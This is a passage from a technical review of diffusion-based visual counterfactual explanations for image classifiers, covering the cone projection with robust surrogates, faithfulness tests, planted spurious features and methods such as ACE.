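Augustin and colleagues claim that for any cone narrower than $90^\circ$, the projected gradient always points in a direction that raises the target's log-probability, but not necessarily the surrogate's. The claim is correct for the direction $u$ to first order, meaning for small enough steps. By construction, $u$ is $30^\circ$ from the target's gradient, so following it raises the target's log-probability at 87% of the fastest possible rate.

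The printed formula is different, because it multiplies $u$ by $\langle u,w\rangle$. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients, and $\theta$ is larger than $\alpha$, then

$$\langle u,w\rangle=\lVert w\rVert\cos(\theta-\alpha).$$

With $\alpha=30^\circ$, this factor is negative when $\theta$ exceeds $120^\circ$, so the direction flips and guidance lowers the target's log-probability. The table gives each log-probability's rate of change along the printed direction, as a fraction of the fastest possible rate for that classifier.

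| Angle between the gradients | Target classifier | Robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 20° | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 60° | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 90° | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 110° | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| 130° | −0.87 | 0.17 |

The printed formula thus gives its guarantee for the surrogate instead of the target. Outside the cone, $\langle g_{\text{cone}},w\rangle=\langle u,w\rangle^2$, which is never negative, so the formula cannot lower the surrogate's log-probability to first order, but it can lower the target's. A true projection would fix this by giving the nearest point of the cone, which beyond $120^\circ$ is the tip, the zero vector. Using $u$ itself would also fix the formula and keep the guarantee for the target.

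This error probably did not affect the published pictures. It requires gradients more than $120^\circ$ apart (a cosine similarity below $-0.5$), so the two classifiers would have to push the image toward the class in systematically conflicting directions. The formula works as intended if their gradients are nearly perpendicular.

Even with the right sign, the class direction is only part of each step. The distance term can pull against it. Let $\varphi$ be the angle between the target's gradient and the direction that leads away from the original photograph. If the covariance is about equal for all pixels, the combined guidance changes the target's log-probability in proportion to

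$$0.1\times0.87-0.15\cos\varphi,$$

which is negative when $\varphi$ is below about $55^\circ$. This can happen once the picture has moved some way in the direction the target's gradient favours, because going back is then the quickest way to reduce the distance. It is also what a closeness term is for, since without it the changes would continue to grow after the class had switched.

The random noise in each step matters less than its size suggests. With 200 evenly spaced steps of the schedule of Ho and colleagues, the sampler adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.2 to each colour value near the halfway point. This noise has a length of about 89, some fifty times that of the class term, 1.8. But almost all of it is perpendicular to the target's gradient. Along that gradient, the noise typically amounts to 0.2 and the class term to 1.5. The diffusion model's denoising also raises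 or lowers the target's log-probability. A classifier's log-probability isn't linear over steps of this size, and a standard classifier's gradient may be quite different after each one.

The claim about ascent is therefore best understood as applying to one part of each step. It does not guarantee that the target classifier will give the finished image a high probability for the intended class, but one can check that probability directly.

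### How wide does the cone have to be?

The cone's angle sets how much the surrogate contributes. Augustin and colleagues varied it from $1^\circ$ to $50^\circ$ while explaining a ConvNeXt, an accurate convolutional network that was not adversarially trained. The table also lists the mixture weights, calculated from the formula for the case where the surrogate's gradient lies outside the cone.

| Cone angle | Weight of target's gradient | Weight of surrogate's orthogonal part | Pictures |
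|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 1.00 | 0.02 | often without features of the new class |
| 15° | 0.97 | 0.26 | often without features of the new class |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 | features of the new class in all |
| 50° | 0.64 | 0.77 | features of the new class in all |

They compromised on $30^\circ$ to stay close to the classifier they were explaining. Beyond $45^\circ$, the surrogate would contribute more than the target.

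When the class direction is $15^\circ$ from the target's own gradient, its component along that gradient is only 3% weaker, and the pictures often fail. They succeed when the surrogate's weight roughly doubles, which is direct evidence that the surrogate makes the features visible. It may bring out features that the target classifier also uses but whose signal is lost in noise, or it may add features of its own that the target happens to accept. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The comparison also covers a small set of images and relies on visual inspection, so the threshold could well differ for other classifiers.

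The failure without any projection is clearer. Besides the ladybug, Augustin and colleagues guided a photograph of a ringlet butterfly towards "monarch", using a Swin Transformer as the target:

| Guidance | Target "weevil" | Target "monarch" |
|---|---|---|
| Swin's gradient alone | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| Robust surrogate's gradient projected onto Swin's cone | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Both columns give the Swin Transformer's own probability for the new class. Using its gradient alone hardly changed either photograph visibly. With the projection, one showed a recognisable weevil and the other a recognisable monarch.

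The monarch result is more surprising. At every step, the projected direction increases the Swin Transformer's log-probability 13% more slowly than the steepest direction would, yet the final probability is twice as high. Following the steepest direction helps little if the next denoising step removes the change or the gradient then points elsewhere. A slightly less steep direction that adds real wing markings can raise the probability more by the end, because the diffusion model keeps the markings and later steps can build on them. However, this is one example, and the sampling is random.

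In the published version of the paper, Augustin and colleagues add that guidance by the Swin Transformer alone also fails when they average its gradient over augmented copies of the image. Shen and colleagues had more success with random augmentation, but they were generating images from noise, with no penalty for differing from an original photograph. Augmentation may be enough to generate a bird of the right species but too weak to change a given animal into another.

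With the projection, Augustin and colleagues produced counterfactuals for three standard ImageNet classifiers, the Swin Transformer, the ConvNeXt and the EfficientNet. Their main display has 48 pictures, with eight photographs each changed to two new classes for each classifier. In 47 of them, the target classifier gives the new class a probability of at least 0.89. The exception is an African grey parrot, at 0.45 for the EfficientNet. The pictures are therefore valid for the target classifiers, at least among the displayed examples.

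The projection needs a robust classifier for the same classes, which Augustin and colleagues list as a limitation because such classifiers can be hard to train. The projection also raises the time for a batch of six pictures from three minutes to five on their hardware. They suggest looking for another way to clean the target classifier's gradient. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* later took the reference gradient from the diffusion model's own implicit classifier instead.

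### Comparison with the earlier methods

FID is a poor measure of counterfactuals unless one chooses the images carefully, because leaving a photograph unchanged gives an excellent score. Boreiko and colleagues saw this with the standard ResNet-50, whose counterfactuals for ordinary photographs showed no features of the new class but had an FID of 9.4, not far from the robust network's 6.9. On unusual photographs, which need a real change to resemble ImageNet, the standard network scored 50.3 and the robust one 22.6.

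Augustin and colleagues divided the ImageNet classes into two groups. They changed photographs from each group into related classes from the other, then compared the results with real photographs from that other group. Leaving the photographs unchanged gives a poor score of 41.5, so a method has to depict the new classes to do well. They also asked 20 researchers in machine learning and related areas, none of whom worked on counterfactuals, to judge pictures for 44 changes of class.

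| | DVCE | Sparse method, $p=1.5$ | Blended Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 17.6 | 25.6 | 27.9 |
| Mean confidence in the new class | 0.932 | 0.945 | 0.825 |
| Sum of absolute pixel changes | 12,799 | 5,139 | 35,678 |
| Meaningful features | 62.0% | 48.4% | 38.7% |
| Realistic | 34.7% | 24.6% | 52.2% |
| Subtle changes | 45.0% | 50.6% | 31.0% |

DVCE had the best FID and the most meaningful features, with almost the same confidence as the sparse method, but it changed the photographs about two and a half times as much. Blended Diffusion was the most realistic in the survey because it sometimes barely changed the photograph. When it was supposed to turn a siamang into a gorilla, 80% of participants found the result realistic and only 20% found meaningful features of a gorilla.

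The settings favoured DVCE to some extent. For the sparse method, Augustin and colleagues used a distance limit of 150, the largest they considered, which gives high confidence but more artefacts. Boreiko and colleagues had mostly used 50, and in their survey respondents judged the pictures meaningful in 63.1% of answers, about the same as DVCE's 62.0%. The percentages aren't directly comparable because the two surveys used different images and alternatives, but DVCE's advantage over a well-tuned sparse method may be smaller than it appears in the table.

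All the figures in this table are for a robust target classifier, ResNet-50. The sparse method can't explain a standard classifier, so Augustin and colleagues used the robust one for all three methods and left out the cone projection. The FID, mean confidence and survey therefore test the diffusion model, the normalised gradients and the distance term. For standard classifiers, the paper's only evidence for the projection is the example pictures, with the target's probability printed above each. A comparable test would repeat the FID measurement and survey on the Swin Transformer, with and without the projection.

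## Do pictures made with a robust surrogate still describe the original classifier?

With the cone projection, the altered image of a ringlet butterfly showed a recognisable monarch, and the Swin Transformer assigned "monarch" a probability of 0.98. The robust surrogate may have supplied the monarch's wing markings, and the probability doesn't show which features the Swin Transformer responded to. A viewer therefore can't conclude from this result alone that the Swin Transformer identifies monarchs by those markings.

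### Three claims about one picture

The weakest claim is validity, and running the target classifier on the finished picture tests it. The surrogate can't bias this test, because the target's output doesn't depend on how the picture was made.

A stronger claim is that the visible feature *causes* the high probability, but leftover adversarial noise from the target's own gradient could cause it instead. For the ladybug, the Swin Transformer gave "weevil" as high a probability when the picture looked unchanged as when the surrogate had helped to draw a weevil, so the probability doesn't show whether the visible weevil contributed. The monarch is better evidence because using the surrogate multiplied the odds of "monarch" by about 55, and the wing markings are the obvious explanation. However, there is only one example of each result.

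The strongest claim is *dominance*, meaning that the visible feature is the one the target relies on most. Suppose wing markings raise a classifier's "monarch" score by 2 and a certain flower in the background raises it by 6. Adding the markings may be enough to change the class. The picture would then be valid and the markings would be a real cause, but the flower would matter three times as much. A developer looking for faults needs to know about the flower, but the picture may not show it if the surrogate's gradient favours wings over flowers.

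*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) warns that it can be hard to tell whether a generated counterfactual reflects the classifier's decision boundary, what the generative model has learned about natural images, or artefacts of the optimisation. A counterfactual made with a robust surrogate may also reflect the surrogate rather than the original classifier.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard. A counterfactual $\tilde{x}$ of an image $x$ is faithful if it is a realistic image, if realistic images close to it also receive the new class, and if the change runs along the direction $w$ in which the classifier's decision mainly varies near $x$:

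$$|\cos(x-\tilde{x},\,w)|\approx1.$$

For a standard classifier, the last condition can conflict with the aim of showing people a change they can see. In the model with one visible and one hidden direction, $w$ is $(1,\ 33)$, so a change perfectly aligned with $w$ is almost invisible. The paper acknowledges that nobody can check the conditions directly for real images, and it uses substitute measures.

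### What the surrogate may leave out or add

To first order, half of all small changes to an image raise the target classifier's score for a given class. The surrogate helps determine which of these changes the diffusion model makes. Its training makes it ignore non-robust features, which standard classifiers often use, so a picture that shows only the features the surrogate responds to leaves out part of the target's behaviour. *Looking in the mirror* (2025), which proposes another counterfactual method, cites an earlier argument that faithfulness to the model should take priority over plausibility. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) likewise prefer a poor picture that correctly shows the features a classifier uses to a beautiful one that doesn't.

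One can reply that an explanation has to be visible to people. If the target relies partly on patterns nobody can see, no readable picture will show them, but a picture of the visible part is still useful. Augustin and colleagues also chose a narrow cone to keep guidance close to the target's gradient.

The point about visibility is a good reason to leave features out, since a caption can warn the viewer that the picture is incomplete. It doesn't justify adding a feature that the target classifier ignores. The cone doesn't prevent such additions, because it limits the angle between two gradients across all pixel values without separating visible features from hidden ones.

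Adding a third direction to the two-direction model shows how pictures made with a robust surrogate can misrepresent the original classifier. The new direction is a visible feature that affects only the surrogate, which gives both visible features equal weight. The table lists each gradient, scaled to length 1, and the direction that the 30° cone produces.

| Feature | Target's gradient | Surrogate's gradient | Cone direction |
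|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, relevant to both classifiers | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Hidden, relevant only to the target | 1.00 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Visible, relevant only to the surrogate | 0 | 0.71 | 0.35 |

Following the cone direction raises the target's score at 87% of the fastest possible rate, as intended, but the hidden pattern accounts for about 99% of that rise. A viewer would see two features of almost equal strength, one of which has no effect on the target. The picture would be valid, but both stronger claims about it would be false.

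These numbers are invented, and they describe the gradients before the denoiser filters them. At the noisier steps, the denoiser removes much of the hidden pattern before the projection. Still, the example shows that a target's gradient can make up most of each step numerically while the surrogate determines almost everything a person sees. Experiments are needed to test whether this happens with real classifiers.

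### Swapping the surrogate

If the surrogate determined the visible result, replacing it should change the picture. In an appendix, Augustin and colleagues made pictures from two starting photographs with every combination of three surrogates and their three standard targets. The surrogates were the ResNet-50 from their other experiments and two robust transformers, XCiT and DeiT.

All three target classifiers gave the new classes high probabilities with every surrogate, and the pictures showed meaningful features. For a given target, changing the surrogate altered the picture about as little as changing the random seed. Augustin and colleagues separately show pictures from three seeds for the Swin Transformer and describe the differences as subtle.

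This suggests that the pictures don't depend on the quirks of one ResNet-50, but the evidence is limited because the researchers compared the pictures by eye and used only two photographs. The three surrogates were also less independent than their designs suggest. All of them had learned the ImageNet classes, and the researchers had used the same fine-tuning method to make each one resist changes under several distance measures. If all three surrogates would add the same wing markings, swapping them can't reveal that the markings came from a surrogate.

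The nine combinations also allow a more informative comparison, between pictures made with the same surrogate for different targets, but the paper doesn't report it. If these pictures also differed no more than pictures made with different random seeds, nobody could tell from a picture which classifier it was supposed to explain. In their main comparison of the three targets, Augustin and colleagues observe that the changes towards "stupa" and "church" concentrated on roofs and towers for all three. This could be because the three classifiers rely on the same parts of a building, or because the same surrogate supplies roofs and towers to all of them.

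A numerical version of the swap test would need to measure visible features, because pixel changes could be very similar even if the visible parts had nothing in common. If two surrogates contributed unrelated directions, the two resulting guidance directions for the same target would still have a cosine similarity of 0.75, because both include the target's gradient.

### Could the swap test have failed?

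Robust networks may be too similar for this test to fail, which would make it uninformative. Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, compared networks of different designs and found that they became more alike as their robustness increased.

The usual comparison shows the same photographs to two networks and records the activations in one layer of each. With the activations in matrices $R$ and $R'$, one row per photograph and each column shifted to mean zero, a common measure called linear CKA is

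$$\text{CKA}(R,R')=\frac{\lVert R'^{T}R\rVert_F^2}{\lVert R^{T}R\rVert_F\,\lVert R'^{T}R'\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means more similar networks.

This measure can rate two networks as similar when they use different features. Suppose one network detects only cat tails and the other only cat ears. Most photographs that show a cat's ears also show its tail, so the networks' activations agree. In *a better index of similarity*, his own account of the work, Jones distinguishes the two features with representation inversion, the procedure Engstrom and colleagues used to match one photograph to another. Matching a photograph of a toucan to one of a cat in the first network produces a toucan with a cat's tail. The second network doesn't respond to this image as it would to a cat,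 because it detects ears.

Across nine network designs trained on ImageNet, the average CKA was 0.67 on ordinary photographs but much lower on inverted ones. It rose with robustness. A robust network also became more similar to non-robust networks, an overlap that Jones and colleagues describe as asymmetric.

The overlap supports using a surrogate, because it suggests that standard networks respond to many of the features a robust network uses, though it doesn't show that a standard network relies on them most. Similarity between robust networks weakens the swap test, since three similar surrogates would produce similar pictures even if the target contributed nothing visible. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) also found this similarity on CIFAR-10, where adversarially trained networks of different designs came to ignore many of the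 same changes.

More recent results are less uniform. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, repeated the comparison with four similarity measures and three datasets. On ImageNet, internal activations again became more similar as robustness increased. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet, only one of the four measures showed a significant trend for ordinary images, though all four did for inverted ones.

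As robustness increased, pairs of networks chose the same class for ordinary photographs less often. Klabunde and colleagues traced this disagreement to the last layer, which turns activations into class scores. When they trained a new last layer for the most robust ImageNet networks, the networks agreed more often, even though they became less accurate.

This matters because guidance follows the gradient of a class probability, which passes through the last layer, so two surrogates with similar internal features could still produce different pictures. On inverted images, however, more robust networks did make more similar predictions, and those images contain mainly the features one network uses. The swap test could therefore have failed, but probably not easily. In addition, the finding of Jones and colleagues came from convolutional networks, whereas two of the three surrogates were transformers.

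Augustin and colleagues also made counterfactuals for each of the three robust networks alone, without a standard target, and noted variations specific to each network. If these variations were larger than those between seeds and shrank when a standard target was added, the target would have to be responsible for the shrinkage. Testing this would require making both sets of pictures from the same photographs with the same seeds and measuring the differences.

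### Faults that appeared in some classifiers only

A more direct test uses faults that the surrogate and the target don't share. A classifier can learn a *spurious feature*, something that often appears with a class in the training photographs but isn't part of the object. Boreiko and colleagues had found three in the robust ResNet-50. Its counterfactuals for "granny smith", a green apple, contained text. Those for "white shark" contained the bars of a cage, because many training photographs show the cages that protect divers. Those for "tench", a fish, contained human faces and hands, because anglers often hold up their catch.

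Augustin and colleagues used their diffusion method to look for these features in the robust ResNet-50, the Swin Transformer and the ConvNeXt. Shark cages, faces and hands appeared for the two standard classifiers too, but only in some of the pictures. The text in the "granny smith" pictures appeared only for the robust ResNet-50.

The missing text is the paper's best evidence that the surrogate doesn't simply impose its own features. The same ResNet-50 was the surrogate for both standard classifiers, so its bias toward text should have affected the guidance at every step. Augustin and colleagues suggest that the standard classifiers may not have this bias because they were pretrained on a much larger version of ImageNet, but add that this needs more analysis.

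Another possible explanation is that text appears only when the robust network's gradient has its full weight. That gradient supplies the whole class direction when the robust network is the target. When the network is only the surrogate, the weight of its contribution falls to about half, while the distance penalty stays the same. Text would then be missing for any standard target, whatever that target had learned. One could test this by keeping the surrogate and replacing the standard target with a network with random weights. If the text came back, the real targets must have suppressed it.

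The method also revealed two faults that nobody had reported with the earlier method. Pictures for "bee" gained flowers but no bee, and pictures for "tiger cat" gained the face of a tiger. Both faults appeared to varying degrees for the robust ResNet-50, the Swin Transformer and the ConvNeXt. The training photographs may explain them. In many "bee" photographs the flower is much larger than the bee, and the "tiger cat" class contains photographs of tigers, although ImageNet has a separate class for them.

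These findings are better evidence about ImageNet than about the surrogate's influence. All three classifiers learned from photographs with the same faults, so the Swin Transformer and the ConvNeXt probably associate flowers with bees. But the surrogate has the same fault, so it could have supplied the flowers even if the targets had not. The text, a fault of the surrogate, did not appear in the pictures. An example of the opposite, a fault of the target that the surrogate doesn't share, would be more informative, but the paper has none.

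A developer can use the generated counterfactuals only to form a hypothesis, then test it on real photographs. If the counterfactuals suggest that the Swin Transformer associates bees with flowers, the developer can collect photographs of flowers without bees and measure how often the classifier predicts "bee". These photographs contain no noise from the classifier's gradient and no features from the surrogate.

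### Controls with the existing classifiers

The simplest control is to make the picture with the surrogate's gradient alone and then run the target classifier on it. Augustin and colleagues show such pictures for the ladybug and the ringlet butterfly, next to those made with the cone projection. The probability above both is 1.00, but it appears to come from the robust network, and the probability from the target, a Swin Transformer, would be more useful.

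If the Swin Transformer also gave the surrogate's picture a probability close to 1, this would support the claim that the visible wing markings cause its answer, because its gradient wasn't used to add noise to the picture. It would also mean that the picture isn't specific to the Swin Transformer. Any classifier that recognises monarchs might give it a high probability, and the Swin Transformer's gradient would have contributed little that a viewer could see. If the Swin Transformer instead gave a low probability to the surrogate's picture but a high one to the picture from the cone projection, the difference between the two pictures would be worth studying.

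A second check restores the original pixels where the wings changed in the finished picture, then runs the target classifier again. If the probability stays high, something outside the wings is responsible. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) instead limits changes to a chosen region during generation, so that people can draw causal conclusions about the classifier.

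Both approaches show which part of the picture affects the probability, but they can't separate the effect of the wing markings from that of any invisible noise in the same pixels. If restoring the wings lowers the probability, the loss of the noise may be the reason. The surrogate's own picture helps separate the two, because it should contain the markings without noise aimed at the target.

The removal can also be gradual. To plot an insertion curve for a saliency map, researchers start from a blurred image, restore the most important pixels first, and track the classifier's prediction as more pixels return (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026). If the map is faithful, the curve rises quickly. For a counterfactual, one could start from the original photograph and copy in the most visible changes first. If the probability rose only after the faint changes were added, that would point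 to noise.

### Randomising the target's weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a different kind of test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A network's weights contain everything it has learned, so an explanation should change when random numbers replace them. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights all at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or one layer at a time while keeping the others intact, and compared each new saliency map with the original. In a second test, they trained the network on randomly assigned labels.

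According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed. For a handwritten zero, most methods gave very similar maps for a properly trained network and for one trained on random labels. Some maps that looked much the same still differed on a similarity measure, so a comparison of counterfactuals should use both visual inspection and such a measure.

The test would be especially revealing for the cone projection, because the surrogate would contribute the same share of every step even though a network with random weights has learned nothing about monarchs. If the pictures still showed a monarch, its visible features would have to come from the surrogate and the diffusion model. The random network might not give such a picture a high probability. If it didn't, the ordinary validity check, which has no counterpart for saliency maps, would reveal the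 problem.

Even then, the original picture could be useful, because the trained Swin Transformer might respond to the monarch's wings, and the surrogate-only control could show this. But a developer would learn nothing about the Swin Transformer from the picture's appearance beyond how it classifies that picture, and could learn as much by testing it on photographs of monarchs.

Passing the test would be weaker evidence than failing it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls these checks necessary but not sufficient, and the choice of images can affect the outcome. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the ordinary gradient method, failed the original weight test but passed when *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Its maps highlighted the right object for the trained network but not for the random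 one. Photographs with a single central animal may be too easy, since almost any method will change the animal.

*CounterFlow* (2026), which makes counterfactuals by flow matching, includes a milder experiment of this type on CIFAR-10. The researchers kept their method unchanged and replaced the classifier it explains. One replacement was the original network with input rescaling removed, which lowered its accuracy to 86.3%. Validity stayed at 100%, and both FID measures stayed within two points of their usual values. With an adversarially robust network, validity fell to 83.5%, but one of the FID measures reached its best value, 55.72.

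The researchers count the stable results for the impaired network as a strength, since a counterfactual method shouldn't need an accurate classifier. The perfect validity suggests that the method adapted the pictures to the classifier, because a network with 86.3% accuracy would misclassify some ordinary pictures of the class. But neither validity nor FID measures whether the adaptation was visible. Finding out would require comparing the features in the two sets of pictures.

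### Planting a feature

The problem with all these tests is that nobody knows which features a classifier trained on ordinary photographs uses. Researchers can solve this by planting a feature. They mark the training images so that the mark predicts the class, train a classifier on them, confirm that it relies on the mark, and then check whether the counterfactuals reveal it.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives an example with photographs of faces that carry a watermark. To change "not smiling" into "smiling", one counterfactual changes the face, while another leaves the face alone and makes the watermark more opaque. The study calls the second picture a false counterfactual because a watermark doesn't make anyone smile. However, the second picture is the more useful explanation of a classifier that relies on the watermark.

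Bender and colleagues used planted features to compare four diffusion-based methods on several binary tasks. In one, a copyright tag in the corner of face photographs correlated with smiling. In another, called Square, the brightness of a square should have determined the class, but the brightness of the background correlated with that of the square. The background covered more pixels, so the classifier learned to use it instead. A third used microscope images of tissue from the Camelyon17 dataset, with all malignant samples from one hospital and all benign ones from another.

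Their measures correspond closely to the three claims. The flip rate is the share of attempts that change the target's decision, which is validity. To detect leftover noise, they trained a copy of the target from different random starting weights to imitate its outputs, then counted how many of the successful pictures also changed the copy's decision. They call this share the non-adversarial rate. For dominance, they identified the dominant feature, measured how often it really outweighs its competitor, $R_{\text{true}}$, and how often it changed in the counterfactuals, $R_{\text{actual}}$. The dominant rate is

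$$\frac{R_{\text{actual}}}{R_{\text{true}}},$$

which can slightly exceed 100%.

The last measure, the gain, tests whether the pictures help repair the classifier. A simulated user who knows the true features inspects the counterfactuals and proposes corrections to the training data. The gain is the share of the classifier's errors that retraining on the corrected data removes, measured on images without the planted correlation. All figures in the table are percentages, and the target classifier is a ResNet-18.

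| Task | Method | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Dominant rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile with tag | ACE | 34.0 | 55.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 |
| | DiME | 88.5 | 12.4 | 74.7 | 3.0 |
| | FastDiME | 57.5 | 14.8 | 86.6 | 8.3 |
| | SCE | 94.0 | 100.0 | 81.7 | 69.6 |
| Square | ACE | 3.4 | 100.0 | 36.7 | 0.0 |
| | DiME | 31.9 | 28.4 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| | FastDiME | 24.0 | 36.7 | 7.4 | −3.3 |
| | SCE | 100.0 | 96.1 | 103.9 | 93.4 |
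| Camelyon17 | ACE | 56.5 | 29.2 | 12.8 | 7.0 |
| | DiME | 93.0 | 44.6 | 2.1 | −3.8 |
| | FastDiME | 77.5 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 16.3 |
| | SCE | 53.0 | 100.0 | 64.8 | 22.0 |

One of the three claims can hold while another fails. On the faces with the tag, DiME changed the target's decision in 88.5% of attempts, but only 12.4% of those pictures changed the copy's decision. On the same smiling task without the tag, this non-adversarial rate was 91.0%, so a method can look reliable on one dataset and fail on a closely related one. On Camelyon17, DiME's flip rate was 93.0%, but its dominant rate was only 2.1%. Someone who checked only validity would have trusted these pictures and missed the classifier's main fault.

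SCE, the method that Bender and colleagues propose, did best overall. It also uses a surrogate, but a *distilled* one, which is a second network that learns to imitate the target's outputs. Its training images are altered with adversarial attacks and in other ways to make its gradients smoother. On Square, removing this surrogate reduced the flip rate from 100% to 2%. Because the surrogate learns from the target's outputs, it can pick up the target's reliance on a tag or a background. The robust ResNet-50 of Augustin and colleagues learned from ImageNet labels, independently of the targets, so it cannot acquire a fault that only one of them has.

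The non-adversarial rate is less conclusive than its name suggests, because it detects only noise that works on a single set of weights. Non-robust features can transfer between networks, and a copy that imitates the target is especially likely to share them. The measure may also favour SCE, since SCE's surrogate and the test network are distilled from the same target. The gain is harder to raise with invisible noise, because the simulated user has to judge from the picture which feature changed. SCE also had the highest gain on all three tasks, though its lead was much smaller on Camelyon17.

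Retraining on extra pictures might improve a classifier even if nobody judged them sensibly. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), which repairs classifiers in a similar way, includes a control for this, a "random teacher" that accepts or rejects each counterfactual by chance. It also has an automatic judge. A mask $M$ is $+1$ at pixels that belong to the real cause of the class and $-1$ elsewhere, and the sign of

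$$\langle\,|x-\tilde{x}|,\,M\,\rangle$$

shows whether most of the change fell on the real cause or outside it. With a planted tag, whose position is known exactly, the same calculation would show whether a counterfactual had changed the tag without anyone having to look at the picture.

Bender and colleagues didn't test the cone projection, and their tasks have two classes rather than ImageNet's thousand, but their design would suit it well. One could train a standard target and a robust surrogate twice each, once with a tag on the photographs of one class and once without, and make counterfactuals with all four pairings. The decisive pairing is a target that relies on the tag and a surrogate trained without it, because the tag would then have to come from the target's own gradient. If the tag appeared with this pairing, but not when only the surrogate had learned it, the pictures would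 describe the target. If it appeared only when the surrogate had learned it, they would describe the surrogate.

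## Can a diffusion model explain an ordinary classifier without a robust surrogate?

Bender and colleagues left the cone projection out of their planted-feature tests, but *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* includes a simpler check. It compares two counterfactuals of the same photograph, one made with the cone projection and one with the robust surrogate alone. The two versions looked very similar, both for a tench changed into an eel and for a bulbul changed into a goldfinch. In the paper's 2023 preprint, the gradients of the target classifier and the surrogate were more than 60° apart in 97.73% of cases over 100 images, so the surrogate contributes its fixed share to nearly every step.

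The researchers compared only a few examples by eye, but the similarity is a good reason to look for methods without a surrogate. These methods still have to separate visible changes from hidden ones, and most leave this to the diffusion model. That creates a problem if the diffusion model also receives the name of the new class, because it can then generate the class without the classifier.

### Attacking through a filter

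Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, use the diffusion model to clean an adversarial attack. Their method, ACE, is one of the four that Bender and colleagues tested. It searches for an altered photograph $x'$ that minimises

$$L\big(F_\tau(x'),\,y\big)+\lambda_d\,d(x',x),$$

where $L$ is the target classifier's loss for the new class $y$ and $d$ is the distance from the original photograph $x$. The filter $F_\tau$ adds noise to $x'$ up to level $\tau$, then removes it step by step with the diffusion model. The classifier therefore receives a finished image, not the blurred average of the one-step estimate. The gradient runs back through every denoising step to the pixels. The search takes 50 PGD steps with no limit on the size of the change, so only the distance term keeps $x'$ close to the photograph.

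For faces, $\tau$ was 5 out of 50 steps. On the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, $\bar\alpha_\tau$ is about 0.90 a tenth of the way into the noise. For a direction in which images vary with variance $\lambda$, an ideal filter multiplies the gradient by

$$\frac{\bar\alpha_\tau\lambda}{1-\bar\alpha_\tau+\bar\alpha_\tau\lambda}.$$

In the two-direction model, this turns the classifier's gradient of $(1,\ 33)$ into about $(0.90,\ 0.26)$, so the visible feature dominates. A hidden pattern would have to be about 130 times as strong to keep its original effect on the classifier.

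Real filters are less reliable. To save memory, Jeanneret and colleagues built the attack with a few coarse denoising steps. When they passed the altered faces through the diffusion model again, 99.97% kept the new "smile" label with the same coarse steps, but only 93.37% did with all the steps. This suggests that some of the changes depended on the exact filter used in the search, much as an adversarial example depends on a particular network. Bender and colleagues also measured low non-adversarial rates for ACE on the tagged faces and the tissue images, which suggests that noise gets through the filter.

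The filter can also alter parts of the picture unrelated to the class, such as the hair when only the smile should change. ACE therefore has a second stage that marks the regions that changed most, restores the rest from the original photograph, and uses the diffusion model to blend the two.

ACE changed the classifier's answer in at least 95% of cases on faces and driving scenes, but it succeeded less often on ImageNet. When the classes were zebra and sorrel horse, it changed a ResNet-50's answer in 81% of cases with a Euclidean distance penalty and in 47% with a penalty on absolute differences. Jeanneret and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the complexity of ImageNet, where a classifier also uses an object's surroundings. The low noise level may also contribute, because it preserves the animal's shape.

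Their best evidence that the pictures reflect the classifier comes from real photographs. Many counterfactuals from "young" to "old" added a frown, so the researchers photographed a person with and without a frown, and the classifier's prediction changed. Counterfactuals for "smile" added high cheekbones and red cheeks. The classifier then labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up raised its confidence. These were only a few photographs, but they contained no adversarial noise and nothing generated by a diffusion model.

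ACE's diffusion model learned which changes look natural but doesn't receive the new class, so the target's gradient has to determine which of those changes to make. Some features could still come from the diffusion model, because it also learns which features usually occur together. If the mouth starts to smile, the diffusion model may raise the cheeks whether or not the classifier responds to them. The test with real cheekbones showed that this can't be the whole explanation for that feature. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) also discusses the diffusion model as a filter, for networks that output a number instead of a class.

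### Averaging gradients over the sampling steps

ACE is slow because each of its 50 attack steps includes several denoising steps. In their work on faces, Vaeth and colleagues keep ordinary classifier guidance with the one-step estimate and steady the gradient by averaging it over the sampling steps.

They trained two copies of MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network, to recognise the label "female" in 64-by-64-pixel photographs. One copy learned from clean images. The other, which they call "robust", learned from images with diffusion noise, so it is noise-aware but had no adversarial training. The clean-trained classifier's accuracy fell to chance within the first quarter of the 400 noise steps.

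The one-step estimate restored most of the accuracy but not the full stability of the gradient. To measure stability, Vaeth and colleagues added the same noise to a photograph at two adjacent strengths and computed

$$S_g=\frac{\lVert\nabla f(x_t)-\nabla f(x_{t-1})\rVert}{\lVert x_t-x_{t-1}\rVert},$$

where $f$ stands for the classifier's output. With the one-step estimate, $f$ takes the denoised image as its input.

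Their solution is an exponential moving average. If $g_k$ is the gradient at sampling step $k$, guidance follows

$$\nu_k=m\,\nu_{k-1}+(1-m)\,g_k,\qquad m=0.99.$$

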